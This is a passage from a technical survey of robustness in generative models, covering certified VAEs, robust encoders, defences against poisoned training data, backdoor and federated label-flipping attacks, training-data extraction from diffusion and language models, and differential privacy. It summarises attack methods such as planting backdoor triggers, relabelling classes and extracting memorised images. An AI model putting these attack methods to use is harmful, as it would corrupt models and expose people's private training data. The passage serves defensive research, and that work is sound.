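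A better attack could do little more damage to the MNIST model trained at 0.1. The guarantee is 11 below the clean ELBO over the whole test set, and the attack on ten digits already lowered the ELBO by 9. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee is 158 below the clean ELBO. Some of that gap may be real weakness, and some comes from the interval method, which ignores relations between values. For example, interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.2] when a number in [0.4, 0.6] is subtracted from itself, although the answer is always 0.

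The fall in ELBO seems to reflect a worse model and not just a looser bound, because MNIST samples lose sharpness and CIFAR-10 samples become blurs as the training budget rises. Training on the bound favours a decoder whose output hardly changes across an interval of codes, and such a decoder probably has to average out detail.

Mixing proVAE with an ordinary VAE, as described for flows, would avoid most of the loss in likelihood but would not protect reconstructions. An image passes through one encoder and one decoder, and if these belong to the ordinary VAE, the attack works as before.

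### Lipschitz-VAE: choosing the guarantee before training

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, limit the change in the reconstruction. A useful limit has to allow for chance, as Camuto and colleagues explain, because the encoder is random and gives different reconstructions of the same image. Almost any change to the input also changes the reconstruction slightly, so there is no clear point of failure like a classifier's change of label. The guarantee therefore has a distance r, a probability q and a margin R:

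P(‖g(z_δ) − g(z)‖₂ ≤ r) > q whenever ‖δ‖₂ < R

Here g is the decoder, and z and z_δ are codes drawn for the original and altered images. In words, a change shorter than R moves the reconstruction by no more than r, with probability above q.

Suppose the decoder has Lipschitz constant a, the encoder's mean has Lipschitz constant b, and the encoder's standard deviations are a fixed vector σ. Changing the input by δ moves the mean by at most b‖δ‖. Allowing for the noise, the average squared distance between z and z_δ is at most b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖². The reconstructions can differ by more than r only if the codes are more than r/a apart. Markov's inequality limits how often a squared distance can greatly exceed its average, and it gives

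R ≥ √((1 − q)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

The developer chooses every quantity on the right before training, and the result holds for all inputs, including images unlike any in the training set. Barrett and colleagues fix the constants by using orthogonal weight matrices and an activation function called GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups and so preserves the length of the vector. Computing such a guarantee takes a single forward pass, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these networks, describes as the lowest computational requirement currently known.

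The guarantees are weak in practice. With r = 8, q = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formula gives a margin of 0.22 when both constants are 5, and 0.05 when both are 10. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, a margin of 0.22 changes each pixel by about two brightness levels, and a margin of 0.05 by about half a level. The distance r = 8 is also large, since a typical digit is about 9 from a blank image.

Barrett and colleagues also estimated the margins with maximum damage attacks, and the estimates were always larger than the guaranteed margins. On average, Lipschitz-VAEs had larger estimated margins than an ordinary VAE at every constant tested. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues traced weak attacks to layers that almost erase some directions. Orthogonal weights cannot do this, so the same attack may work better on a Lipschitz-VAE than on an ordinary one, and the comparison may understate the Lipschitz-VAE's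 advantage.

The useful range of constants was about 5 to 10. Below 5 the reconstructions were too poor, and above 10 the model was about as fragile as an ordinary VAE. Models with a larger average margin had lower reconstruction likelihoods. The guarantee does not measure this loss because it compares two reconstructions with each other, not with the image, so a decoder that always produces the same grey square satisfies it perfectly.

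When a Lipschitz-VAE generates new images, most of the codes it draws also land in regions with few training codes, because the encodings spread far beyond the Gaussian it draws from. They probably spread because a Lipschitz decoder needs distant codes to produce distant images. With a constant of 5, for example, two images can be 10 units apart only if their codes are at least 2 units apart. Barrett and colleagues correct the spread by giving the KL term more weight, which pulls the encodings back towards the Gaussian, but Willetts and colleagues note that a heavier KL term substantially reduces reconstruction quality. Even once the codes fit the Gaussian again, the lower bound for smooth generators still limits how well the decoder can separate clusters.

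### Guarantees that cost less

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) introduced CIVET, which uses intervals but needs neither fixed standard deviations nor Lipschitz limits. The encoder's intervals cover every Gaussian of codes that an allowed change to the input could produce. CIVET finds a box in the latent space that contains at least 95% of the probability of each Gaussian, then passes the box through the decoder. The largest reconstruction error for any code in the box limits the error with 95% probability for any attack within the budget.

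The box has to be large because, with 64 latent variables, its range for each one must contain 99.92% of that variable's probability. Even without an attack, that range extends about 3.4 standard deviations either side of the mean. Training on this box alone makes the model too conservative, so Xu and colleagues also train on two smaller boxes that contain 65% and 80% of the probability.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

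| Training | Clean error | Latent attack | Maximum damage attack | Guaranteed limit | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1 | 56.2 | 80.1 | 209.8 | 45 |
| Adversarial | 4.3 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 76.0 | 68 |
| Lipschitz-VAE | 11.2 | 17.8 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 73 |
| CIVET, one box | 7.5 | – | – | 21.9 | 86 |
| CIVET, three boxes | 6.2 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 296 |

The true worst case for each model lies between the strongest attack and the guaranteed limit. That range is 12.4 to 15.3 for CIVET with three boxes, and a much wider 17.3 to 76.0 for adversarial training. CIVET's tighter guarantee comes with a 51% increase in clean error, compared with 5% for adversarial training, which also withstood the maximum damage attack better. A developer who expects only known attacks may reasonably prefer adversarial training.

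The guarantee adds less to the clean error when the attack budget is smaller. At 2/255, CIVET has a clean error of 4.9 and guarantees an error of at most 5.5 under attack, which is not far above the ordinary model's error with no attack. But CIVET does not always beat the Lipschitz-VAE. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, with fully connected networks, the Lipschitz-VAE had a slightly better guarantee (48.6 against 50.7) but a worse clean error (6.4 against 4.3).

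Xu and colleagues also tested a VAE called FIRE, which predicts the radio channel from a base station to a phone. At the largest budget, CIVET lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of its predictions from 17.8 to 15.8 decibels on clean inputs, and raised the guaranteed ratio from −2.4 to 13.9. The measured attacks are less informative. The ordinary model scored 5.4 decibels under attack at a budget of 15% but 10.2 at 25%. A larger budget should never help the defender, so the attack evidently missed the most damaging changes to the input.

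These are all measures of reconstruction. They leave open whether CIVET's random samples are as blurred as proVAE's.

### Noisier encodings

Willetts and colleagues tried to get robustness with less damage to the reconstructions. They penalise the total correlation of the encodings, KL(q(z)‖∏ q(z_j)), which favours independent latent variables. Here q(z) is the distribution of encodings over the whole dataset and q(z_j) is the distribution of a single latent variable. In their experiments, the penalty also made the encodings noisier, and it harmed the model less than a more heavily weighted KL term did.

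A VAE with one layer of latent variables became harder for an attacker to steer, but its reconstructions got worse. In the Jackman example, its output under attack no longer looked like Wintour, but it did not look like Jackman either. The Seatbelt-VAE therefore adds several layers of latent variables, which give the decoder more information about the image. Every layer has to feed the decoder directly, because in a simple chain an attacker only needs to control the layer next to the output, and the penalty did not help there.

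The Seatbelt-VAE's output under attack still looked like Jackman, and its normal reconstructions kept more facial detail than those of the single-layer model with the penalty. On pictures of chairs and faces, the attacker's loss rose by a factor of about ten million at the strongest penalties. This figure exaggerates the gain because the loss depends on how noisy the encodings are and adds up over the layers. The negative log-likelihood of the target image given the attacked code only doubled.

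The accuracy of classifiers that use the encodings is a more practical measure. On CIFAR-10, attacks reduced accuracy from 57% to 16% with an ordinary VAE and from 48% to 39% with a Seatbelt-VAE. The more robust model was therefore nine points less accurate on clean images. On photographs of house numbers, the Seatbelt-VAE was more accurate both without an attack (78% against 72%) and with one (57% against 15%).

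Part of the benefit may depend on the dataset. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) found no consistent gain from the total correlation penalty in single-layer models on MNIST and two variants of it. The paper did not repeat the test with a Seatbelt-VAE.

### Correcting the encoding at test time

Kuzina and colleagues correct a trained VAE's codes at inference time, without changing the VAE itself. The trained decoder implies a second way to encode an image x, the posterior p(z|x) ∝ p(x|z)p(z), which gives high probability to codes that decode to something like x. The encoder only approximates this posterior, and the attack exploits the encoder's errors. An altered photograph of Jackman still looks like Jackman, so the posterior should give high probability to his codes even when the encoder's output is close to Wintour's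 code.

The defence starts from the encoder's code and runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each step gives the code a random push, follows the gradient of the log-posterior for a short distance, and accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the codes converge to the posterior. Kuzina and colleagues show that the total variation distance between the corrected codes and the encoder's codes for the clean image is at most the sum of three errors. The first shrinks as the chain runs longer, the second depends on how far the attack moves the posterior itself, and the third is the encoder's ordinary inaccuracy. They prove that the second becomes negligible only for very small attacks, so the bound helps explain why the method works but does not certify its robustness.

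The table compares an ordinary VAE with and without the correction. Similarity is how closely the reconstruction of the attacked image matches that of the clean image, where 1 means identical. Accuracy is for a classifier trained on the VAE's codes. The attacks have a budget of 0.1.

| Dataset | Similarity under attack, without / with | Accuracy under attack, without / with | Clean accuracy, without / with |
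|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.08 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.56 |
| Coloured MNIST, digit | 0.36 / 0.96 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 1.00 / 0.42 |

The defence greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs, although Kuzina and colleagues say that it does not reduce clean performance. Their claim holds for reconstructions, whose error on MNIST fell from 579 to 478, and for random samples, which cannot change because the decoder stays the same. The classifier was trained on the encoder's mean codes, and the correction moves codes to regions not covered in that training. Retraining it on corrected codes might recover some of the lost accuracy.

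The correction is also slow, since the chains run for up to 1,000 steps per image. Its robustness against an attacker who knows about it is uncertain. Kuzina and colleagues found such attacks much harder to construct, but HMC combines randomness with a long chain of computation, and Athalye and colleagues found that both can hide gradients. Kuzina and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks have yet to be tried.

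The Seatbelt-VAE and the HMC correction offer no guarantee against untried attacks. proVAE and CIVET do, but the developer has to compute the guarantee for each new image, and training only makes a good one likely. Only the Lipschitz-VAE guarantees the same margin for every input. Its proof no longer applies if a developer adds the HMC correction, because the proof assumes that the codes come straight from the encoder.

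### The autoencoders inside image generators

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion use a VAE to compress images and run the diffusion process on the compressed codes. The encoder is a weak point. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that attacks become much less effective without the encoder's gradients. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is far larger than the certified VAEs above, which have only a few layers each.

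In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to make this encoder more robust, but without a guarantee. They fine-tuned it to reconstruct the clean image from an attacked one, with an attack budget of 8/255. A second loss term kept its codes for clean images close to the original codes, so that the existing decoder and diffusion model would still work. The results below are for reconstructed photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means more accurate pixels, and a lower perceptual distance means the images look more alike to a neural network.

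| Encoder | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | Perceptual distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.68 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
| Adversarial, with the second term | 24.46 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| Adversarial, without it | 26.55 | 0.23 | 15.46 |

With the second term, FID improved and perceptual distance became slightly worse. Without it, pixel accuracy improved but FID nearly doubled, which is consistent with blurring. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can improve both fidelity and robustness. But the baseline is the original encoder, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the attacks.

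The weight on the second term sets the trade-off. Lee and colleagues tested three weights on images altered by PhotoGuard, which adds invisible changes to photographs to stop others from editing them with AI. Weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave reconstructions with FIDs of 75.9, 28.5 and 19.9, compared with 109.5 for the original encoder. They chose 0.01 to preserve quality on clean images.

The "attacker" here may be a person protecting a photograph. With the robust encoder, the FID between edits of the PhotoGuard-protected and unprotected versions of images fell from 221 to 68, so the protection disrupted editing much less. The encoder also weakened two similar tools, Mist and Glaze. Artists use Glaze to protect their style from imitation.

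## Learning from poisoned data: why ignoring outliers can erase rare cases

A guarantee about perturbed inputs is of little use if the training data were wrong, because the model then learns the wrong distribution. The usual defence against poisoned training data is to reduce or remove the influence of unusual examples. This works well when the poison is unusual and the genuine data are not. But rare genuine cases are also unusual, and the data alone may not be enough to distinguish them from poison.

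### Why two explanations can fit the same data

Statisticians often describe poisoning with a model that Peter Huber proposed. Each training example comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − η, and otherwise from a distribution A that the attacker chooses. The learner therefore sees samples from

S = (1 − η)P + ηA

Suppose η = 0.05 and the training set is 95% dogs and 5% foxes. The true data might be all dogs, and the attacker added every fox. Or one true image in 19 might be a fox, and the attacker added only dogs, in which case foxes would still make up 0.95 × 1/19 = 5% of the training set. More data would not help, because both cases produce the same S. The best compromise is a model that generates foxes 2.6% of the time, which is a total variation distance of 0.026 from the truth in either case.

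The same problem arises for any two distributions P₀ and P₁ whose total variation distance is η/(1 − η). The attacker can add to each one whatever the other has more of, and both then produce S = (1 − η)·max(P₀, P₁). Any learned distribution Q must be at least half the gap away from one of them:

max{TV(P₀, Q), TV(P₁, Q)} ≥ η / (2(1 − η))

This floor is 0.026 at η = 0.05 and 0.21 at η = 0.3. The underlying result comes from *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015). Chen, Gao and Ren show in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) that it is tight up to a constant. Their estimator compares candidate distributions in pairs. For each pair, it takes the set of outcomes on which the two differ most and prefers the candidate whose probability for that set is closer to the share of examples that fall in it. One outlier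 among N examples can shift that share by at most 1/N, but it can shift an average by any amount.

The estimator does not need to know η, which nobody can estimate when A could be anything. A developer would see the same 95-to-5 split without an attack.

A model that matched S exactly would be within η of P in total variation, which is less than twice the floor, so by that measure a defence has little to gain over ordinary training. Developers still want a defence because the poisoned 5% may be garbage or something harmful, and because a few extreme examples can distort a model that cannot fit S exactly.

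### Trimming away a genuine mode

The simplest defence is trimming, in which the developer fits a model, deletes the training examples with the lowest likelihood, and fits again. Suppose the data are unpoisoned, with 95% of examples in a common mode and 5% in a rare one, each spread evenly over a region of the same size. The density at each rare example is then 1/19 of the density at each common one. A developer who fears 5% contamination and trims the least likely 5% deletes the whole rare mode.

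The table compares models that keep, halve or drop the rare mode. Each cell gives the total variation distance, followed by the divergence KL(P‖Q) in bits per example.

| Share of rare mode in the model | If the rare mode is poison | If the rare mode is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050 / 0.074 | 0 / 0 |
| 2.5% | 0.025 / 0.037 | 0.025 / 0.014 |
| 0% | 0 / 0 | 0.050 / infinite |

Total variation penalizes the two mistakes equally, but the KL divergence does not. S is at least (1 − η)P everywhere, so a model that learns S has a divergence of at most −log(1 − η), or 0.074 bits at η = 0.05, whatever the attacker adds. A model that drops a genuine mode has an infinite divergence. A developer who cares most about coverage should therefore keep suspicious examples. The drawback is that one output in twenty may be poison, which this divergence barely penalizes.

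Real modes do not have sharp edges. With two well-separated Gaussian modes of equal variance in one dimension, trimming the 5% of data with the lowest exact density removes about 73% of the rare mode and 1.4% of the common one. A second round removes the rest of the rare mode.

### Reducing the pull of unusual examples

Robust losses usually weaken an example's influence instead of deleting it. A diffusion model's squared error ‖u_θ − u‖² has a gradient that grows with the error, so the worst-predicted examples pull hardest on the weights. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, so the pull stops growing there. (Differential privacy also caps each example's pull, and rare groups suffer there too.)

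*RDDPM* (Moradi and Paynabar, 2025) uses such losses to erase rare cases on purpose. It trains a diffusion model to turn a photograph of a damaged product into a picture of an undamaged one, so that the difference between the two shows the defect. The training data include damaged products, which the model should not learn. On a standard set of industrial photographs, the Huber loss raised the detection score for familiar kinds of defect from 0.76 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small gain suggests that this loss erases rare cases only partly.

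A stronger version comes from Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*. At each reverse step, the correct distribution and the model's distribution are Gaussians, which they take to have the same covariance. The KL divergence between them is

m = w_t · ‖u_θ(x_t, t) − u‖²

where w_t depends only on the noise schedule. Standard training minimises m. Li and Dong replace the KL divergence with other divergences between the same two Gaussians, each of which is an increasing function of m. For the squared Hellinger distance, in their scaling, the loss becomes 4(1 − e^(−m/4)). Differentiating it gives the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight of e^(−m/4).

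That weight is 0.98 at m = 0.1, 0.78 at m = 1 and 0.08 at m = 10. An example's pull is proportional to √m · e^(−m/4), which rises until m = 2 and then falls towards zero, so the method is a soft form of trimming. The weight for the other choice, the negative exponential divergence (NED), has no simple formula and eventually falls slightly faster.

The weighting could leave a rare mode poorly learned. If its examples have m = 10 while the common examples have m near zero, a 5% mode gets about as much total weight as a 0.4% mode would in ordinary training. The network then learns the rare mode slowly, so the error on its examples stays high and their weight stays low. Li and Dong acknowledge that fast-falling weights may suppress informative examples early in training and discard useful signal when the data are clean.

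They tested the losses on CIFAR-10 after replacing a share of the images with ones corrupted by noisy patches, blur, speckle or altered contrast. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the FID over three training runs.

| Contamination η | Standard loss | Hellinger | NED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4 ± 12.3 | 31.8 ± 1.7 | 32.4 ± 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 48.8 ± 11.0 | 40.5 ± 5.7 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 67.7 ± 32.6 | 66.5 ± 27.9 | 62.2 ± 18.3 |
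| 0.3 | 93.0 ± 29.6 | 91.9 ± 33.4 | 77.5 ± 19.7 |

On clean data, the three losses are about equal given the spread between runs. At 30% contamination, NED's mean is 15.5 better than the standard loss's, but the standard error of that difference is about 20 if the runs are independent, so the gap could easily be chance. Still, NED had the better mean at every contamination level, and in single runs on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it scored 75.3 against the standard loss's 98.0 at 30% contamination.

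Li and Dong also report that, with one random seed, NED and Hellinger scored 55.1 and 56.2 at 30% contamination, far better than the Huber loss at 94.0. If the table includes those runs, the other two seeds averaged about 89 for NED and 110 for Hellinger, so the comparison means little. On clean data with the same seed, Huber scored better than NED, at 27.8 against 31.6.

The network was small (35 million parameters) and trained for only 100,000 steps, which is why even its clean FIDs are above 30. Li and Dong kept it small for a controlled comparison, but a better-trained network might respond differently because the weights depend on the size of its errors. The corruption was also random, like the noise that adversarial training kept diffusion models from reproducing, whereas an attacker who knew about the weighting could choose poison that the network could easily predict.

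### Reweighting the training data of a GAN

An earlier approach gives each training example a learned weight. Many GANs minimise the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data, and a few distant outliers can dominate it, because every example counts equally, however distant. Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020), in *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, train a generator g, a weighting function w and a discriminator φ on

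min_{g, w} max_φ E_{x∼S}[w(x)φ(x)] − E_z[φ(g(z))]

The discriminator's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The weights cannot be negative, must average 1, and must satisfy E[(w − 1)²] ≤ 2ρ, so ρ limits how unequal they can be. If the developer knows the outlier share η, Balaji and colleagues suggest ρ = η/(2(1 − η)). This is exactly enough to give a share η of the data zero weight and raise the rest equally. (The formula happens to match the floor on total variation, but here it limits the weights and not the error.)

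The same setting can erase a genuine 5% mode, because the objective does not favour a generator that produces both modes correctly over one that produces only the common mode. Equal weights make the loss zero for the first generator, and giving the rare mode zero weight makes it zero for the second.

The method does remove obvious outliers. When Balaji and colleagues mixed handwritten digits into CIFAR-10, the FID against clean CIFAR-10 fell from 37.5 at ρ = 0 to 29.9 at ρ = 0.1, and was 30.2 at ρ = 0.15. When trained on a collection of sketches that contained many other images, an ordinary GAN also generated some non-sketches, but the robust GAN generated only pictures that looked like sketches.

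Both successes depend on outliers that lie far from the other data, which is how Balaji and colleagues define an outlier. *Conditional Unbalanced Optimal Transport Maps* (2026) tested a later method of the same kind on a two-dimensional dataset with 1% outliers. Its advantage over the ordinary method was large when the outliers were far away and shrank as they moved closer. This kind of defence is therefore more likely to ignore a distant genuine mode than poison placed near the common data.

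### Would FID reveal the loss?

Balaji and colleagues also trained on clean data with ρ = 0.3, which would allow weights of zero on up to 37.5% of the examples. On CIFAR-10, their larger network had an FID of 21.57, compared with 21.73 for an ordinary GAN. They infer that the generator dropped no modes.

An experiment by DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor (2020), in *Instance Selection for GANs*, casts doubt on that inference. They trimmed ImageNet to get better pictures from GANs, fitting a Gaussian to the Inception features of each class's images and discarding the least likely half. Among red foxes, the most likely photographs were similar close-ups of faces, while the least likely had odd viewpoints or something in front of the animal. They then scored GANs trained on the remaining half against the full dataset, so the missing images could lower their scores.

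| GAN and training data | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN, all images | 21.4 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| SAGAN, likeliest half | 12.6 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| BigGAN, all images | 11.5 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| BigGAN, likeliest half | 9.6 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

BigGAN's recall fell by a quarter, but its FID improved by 17%. In a longer series of SAGAN runs, FID kept improving until the researchers had discarded about 70% of the images. Up to that point, the better quality of the remaining images outweighed the lost variety. DeVries and colleagues note that part of the improvement may come from using Inception both to select images and to score them, and they warn that the method may completely ignore poorly represented cases.

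FID would therefore be unlikely to reveal a rare mode lost to robust training. CIFAR-10 is also poorly suited to testing for this loss, because its ten classes are equally common. A better test would use a dataset with a known rare class and measure how often, and how well, the defended model generates it.

A developer who tracks only class proportions can miss the loss of rare cases. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) examines models trained repeatedly on generated data. On clothing images, the rare region gained samples in every round because majority examples leaked into it, while the typical rare examples dispersed. Newer measures may help. *CADMA* (2026) scores dropped modes separately from output that concentrates on too few modes. In a test that replaced valid samples with images from outside categories, the dropped-mode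 score initially rose while the concentration score stayed low.

### Poison that hardly changes the distribution

An attacker can also choose poisoned data that does not stand out. In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh (2026) attack a GAN that generates images of a requested class. The GAN is trained by federated learning, in which many clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. Hostile clients relabel one class as another, such as cats as dogs, and can give the relabelled images extra weight. The images are genuine, so a search for strange images would not flag them.

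In the idealised analysis, the learned distribution for "dog" becomes (1 − β)P_dog + βP_cat, which is Huber's model inside a single class. The share of cats grows in proportion to β, but for small β the divergence from the true dogs is

KL(P_dog ‖ (1 − β)P_dog + βP_cat) ≈ (β²/2) · χ²(P_cat‖P_dog)

where χ²(P_cat‖P_dog) = ∫ P_cat²/P_dog − 1 measures how different the two classes are. An attack one tenth as strong produces a tenth as many cats but only a hundredth of the divergence.

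This approximation holds only if the classes overlap, so that every cat picture has some probability under "dog". If they did not overlap, the divergence would be −log(1 − β), roughly β for small attacks, and would shrink no faster than the damage. The measured divergences don't look quadratic either. On CIFAR-10, with relabelling but no extra weight, the estimate rose from 54 at β = 0.09 to 115 at β = 0.5, whereas a quadratic would have risen thirtyfold.

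The FIDs are better evidence that the attack is hard to see. In these CIFAR-10 experiments, hostile clients relabelled all their cat images as dogs and counted them five times.

| Hostile clients, out of 50 | FID, all classes | FID, dogs only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| 50 | 56.0 | 149.2 |

With five hostile clients, about 1% of all training images had false labels. The overall FID rose by 0.3, while the FID for dogs rose by 25.7. Even when every client was hostile, the overall FID rose by only 3.4.

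Shah and Ghosh argue that monitoring each class would not solve the problem, because the attacker can choose any pair of classes and there are too many pairs to check. But FID needs only one score per class, or ten for CIFAR-10, and a jump from 58 to 84 would be easy to notice. A bigger obstacle is that the server needs trustworthy pictures of each class for comparison, and federated learning is designed so that clients don't have to share their data.

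### Information that separates poison from rarity

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, find a similar problem in image classifiers. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in some training images that later controls the classifier's answer. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, and the trained classifier then tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to other pictures. Hats on cats are rare but plausible, so a defence has no general reason to remove them. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption about the clean data or the attack.

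One such assumption is that every important genuine feature appears in more examples than the attacker can plant. This would justify trimming, but Khaddaj and colleagues consider it unrealistic because many useful features are rare. They propose instead that the planted pattern is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the model most. But their example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, so a defense based on this assumption could also single out genuine rare cases.

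Trusted samples provide information that S does not. If foxes make up 5% of the true data, a random set of 59 trusted images has a 95% chance of including at least one. For a case that makes up 0.1% of the data, the same chance requires about 3,000 images. Finding a fox in the trusted set shows that foxes belong in the data, but not that every fox in the training set is genuine. An attacker can still hide poison inside a real rare mode, in which case the developer needs enough trusted foxes to compare with those in the training set.

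Provenance helps if the attacker controls only some of the sources. Fox photos from many independent photographers are harder to fake than fox photos from one new account. Shah and Ghosh suggest robust ways of combining client updates, such as taking a median instead of an average, but did not test them. Like trimming, a median can discard a rare case that comes from only one client, such as the only hospital that treats a certain tumour. The developer needs a reason to trust that hospital, and cannot get one from agreement among the other clients.

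A developer can use labels to protect a rare class by trimming each class separately, as DeVries and colleagues did, so that every class keeps its share of the data. Trimming can still remove unusual examples within a class, and the labels may be false. A classifier trained on trusted data could flag false labels, such as images of cats labelled as dogs.

A developer with none of this information can still look at images before deleting them. Balaji and colleagues' method gave low weights to the stray images in the sketch collection, so a developer could use the weights to list images for people to review. In a set of a million images, the lowest 5% would be 50,000, but reviewing a few hundred of those at random would usually be enough to show whether the list is mostly junk or includes a sizeable group of foxes.

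## Adding noise so that training examples cannot be recovered

A developer may not want a model to reproduce a rare training example exactly, even if the example is genuine, because it may be a person's record. The noise that differential privacy adds to hide one person also obscures small groups, so rare cases lose the most fidelity.

### Memorised examples and how attackers find them

A model has memorised a training example if someone can get it to generate a near-copy. Recovering that copy is called extraction. Membership inference is a milder attack that finds out only whether a known example was in the training set. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the example. As *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, overfitting typically gives training examples a lower loss than unseen ones.

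Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tried both attacks. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, generated 500 images from each, and looked for captions that kept producing almost the same picture. A pixel-distance test identified 94 of the results as near-copies of training images. They also trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and drew about a million samples, which included near-copies of 1,280 different training images.

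Membership inference exposed far more images. Nasr and colleagues trained extra models with and without a given image, recorded each model's loss on it, and checked which group's losses the target model's loss was closer to. This identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of images outside the training set.

Models with better fidelity leaked more training examples. Among a million samples from each model, a GAN with an FID of 13.0 produced 49 near-copies, a GAN with an FID of 2.9 produced 150, and a diffusion model with an FID of 2.9 produced 301.

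Rare images are not always the easiest to extract. The images most exposed to membership inference looked unlike the rest of CIFAR-10, but extraction from Stable Diffusion mostly recovered heavily duplicated pictures. Nasr and colleagues extracted none of Stable Diffusion's 10,000 most unusual training images, though they extracted 3 of the 500 most unusual from Imagen, a larger model from Google. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) argues that typical examples are at greater risk of memorisation.

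Language models memorise unevenly too. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that they memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and are more likely to memorise duplicated ones. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) cites 2026 work on extracting books from commercial and open-weight models. But *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that some studies overstate extraction, because they count short, predictable sequences or use prompts that reveal the answer. It recommends comparing training text with similar text the model never saw.

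### What differential privacy guarantees

A randomised training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε_DP) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The privacy budget ε_DP limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The small number δ allows for rare failures of this limit, and developers usually keep δ below 1/N for a dataset of N records.

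The definition limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members, it can identify at most e^(ε_DP) × 1% of members, plus δ. At ε_DP = 1, this limit is 2.7% plus δ. The 71% that Nasr and colleagues achieved would be impossible at any ε_DP below about 4.3. At ε_DP = 10, a common setting in papers on image generation, the guarantee permits an attack that finds over 99.99% of members at the same false-alarm rate. Real attacks may find far fewer, but the proof does not guarantee this, so the evidence of safety has to come from testing.

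The guarantee still holds after any later processing that does not use the private data again. A developer can generate any number of images from a privately trained model without further privacy loss, but each new use of the private data adds to that loss.

### How DP-SGD spends the budget

The standard training method is DP-SGD, from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Each training step has four parts:

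1. Pick a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ for each example separately, and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and update the weights.
4. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop training when the total reaches the budget.

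With learning rate λ, expected batch size B and standard Gaussian noise ξ, the update is

θ ← θ − (λ/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC·ξ ]

The noise in part 3 usually does the most harm. Its length grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the sum of the clipped gradients is never longer than BC. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues, 2022) used a network with 1.75 million weights and batches of 4,096 handwritten digits. At σ = 1, the noise in each step would be about 1,300C long. The sum of the gradients would be at most 4,096C long, and much shorter when the gradients point in different directions. For a network with 100 million weights, the noise would be 10,000C long. Dockhorn and colleagues found that smaller networks gave better results.

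Random noise partly cancels out over many steps, but part 4 limits how many steps the developer can take. Clipping also adds bias. It shortens a gradient of length 10C by 90% and leaves gradients shorter than C unchanged. Badly learned examples tend to have long gradients, so clipping can limit how well the model learns rare cases, much as the robust losses for poisoned data do. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) treats the choice of C as a trade-off between bias and variance, since raising C reduces the bias but increases the noise.

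Nasr and colleagues found that training their CIFAR-10 diffusion models with DP-SGD diverged even at a privacy budget of about 50. Training also failed with clipping alone or noise alone.

Dockhorn and colleagues successfully trained diffusion models with differential privacy on simpler images, partly by averaging each image's loss over many random noise levels before clipping. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each image still contributes one gradient of length at most C. On MNIST at ε_DP = 1, using 32 noise levels instead of 1 lowered FID from 76.9 to 34.8.

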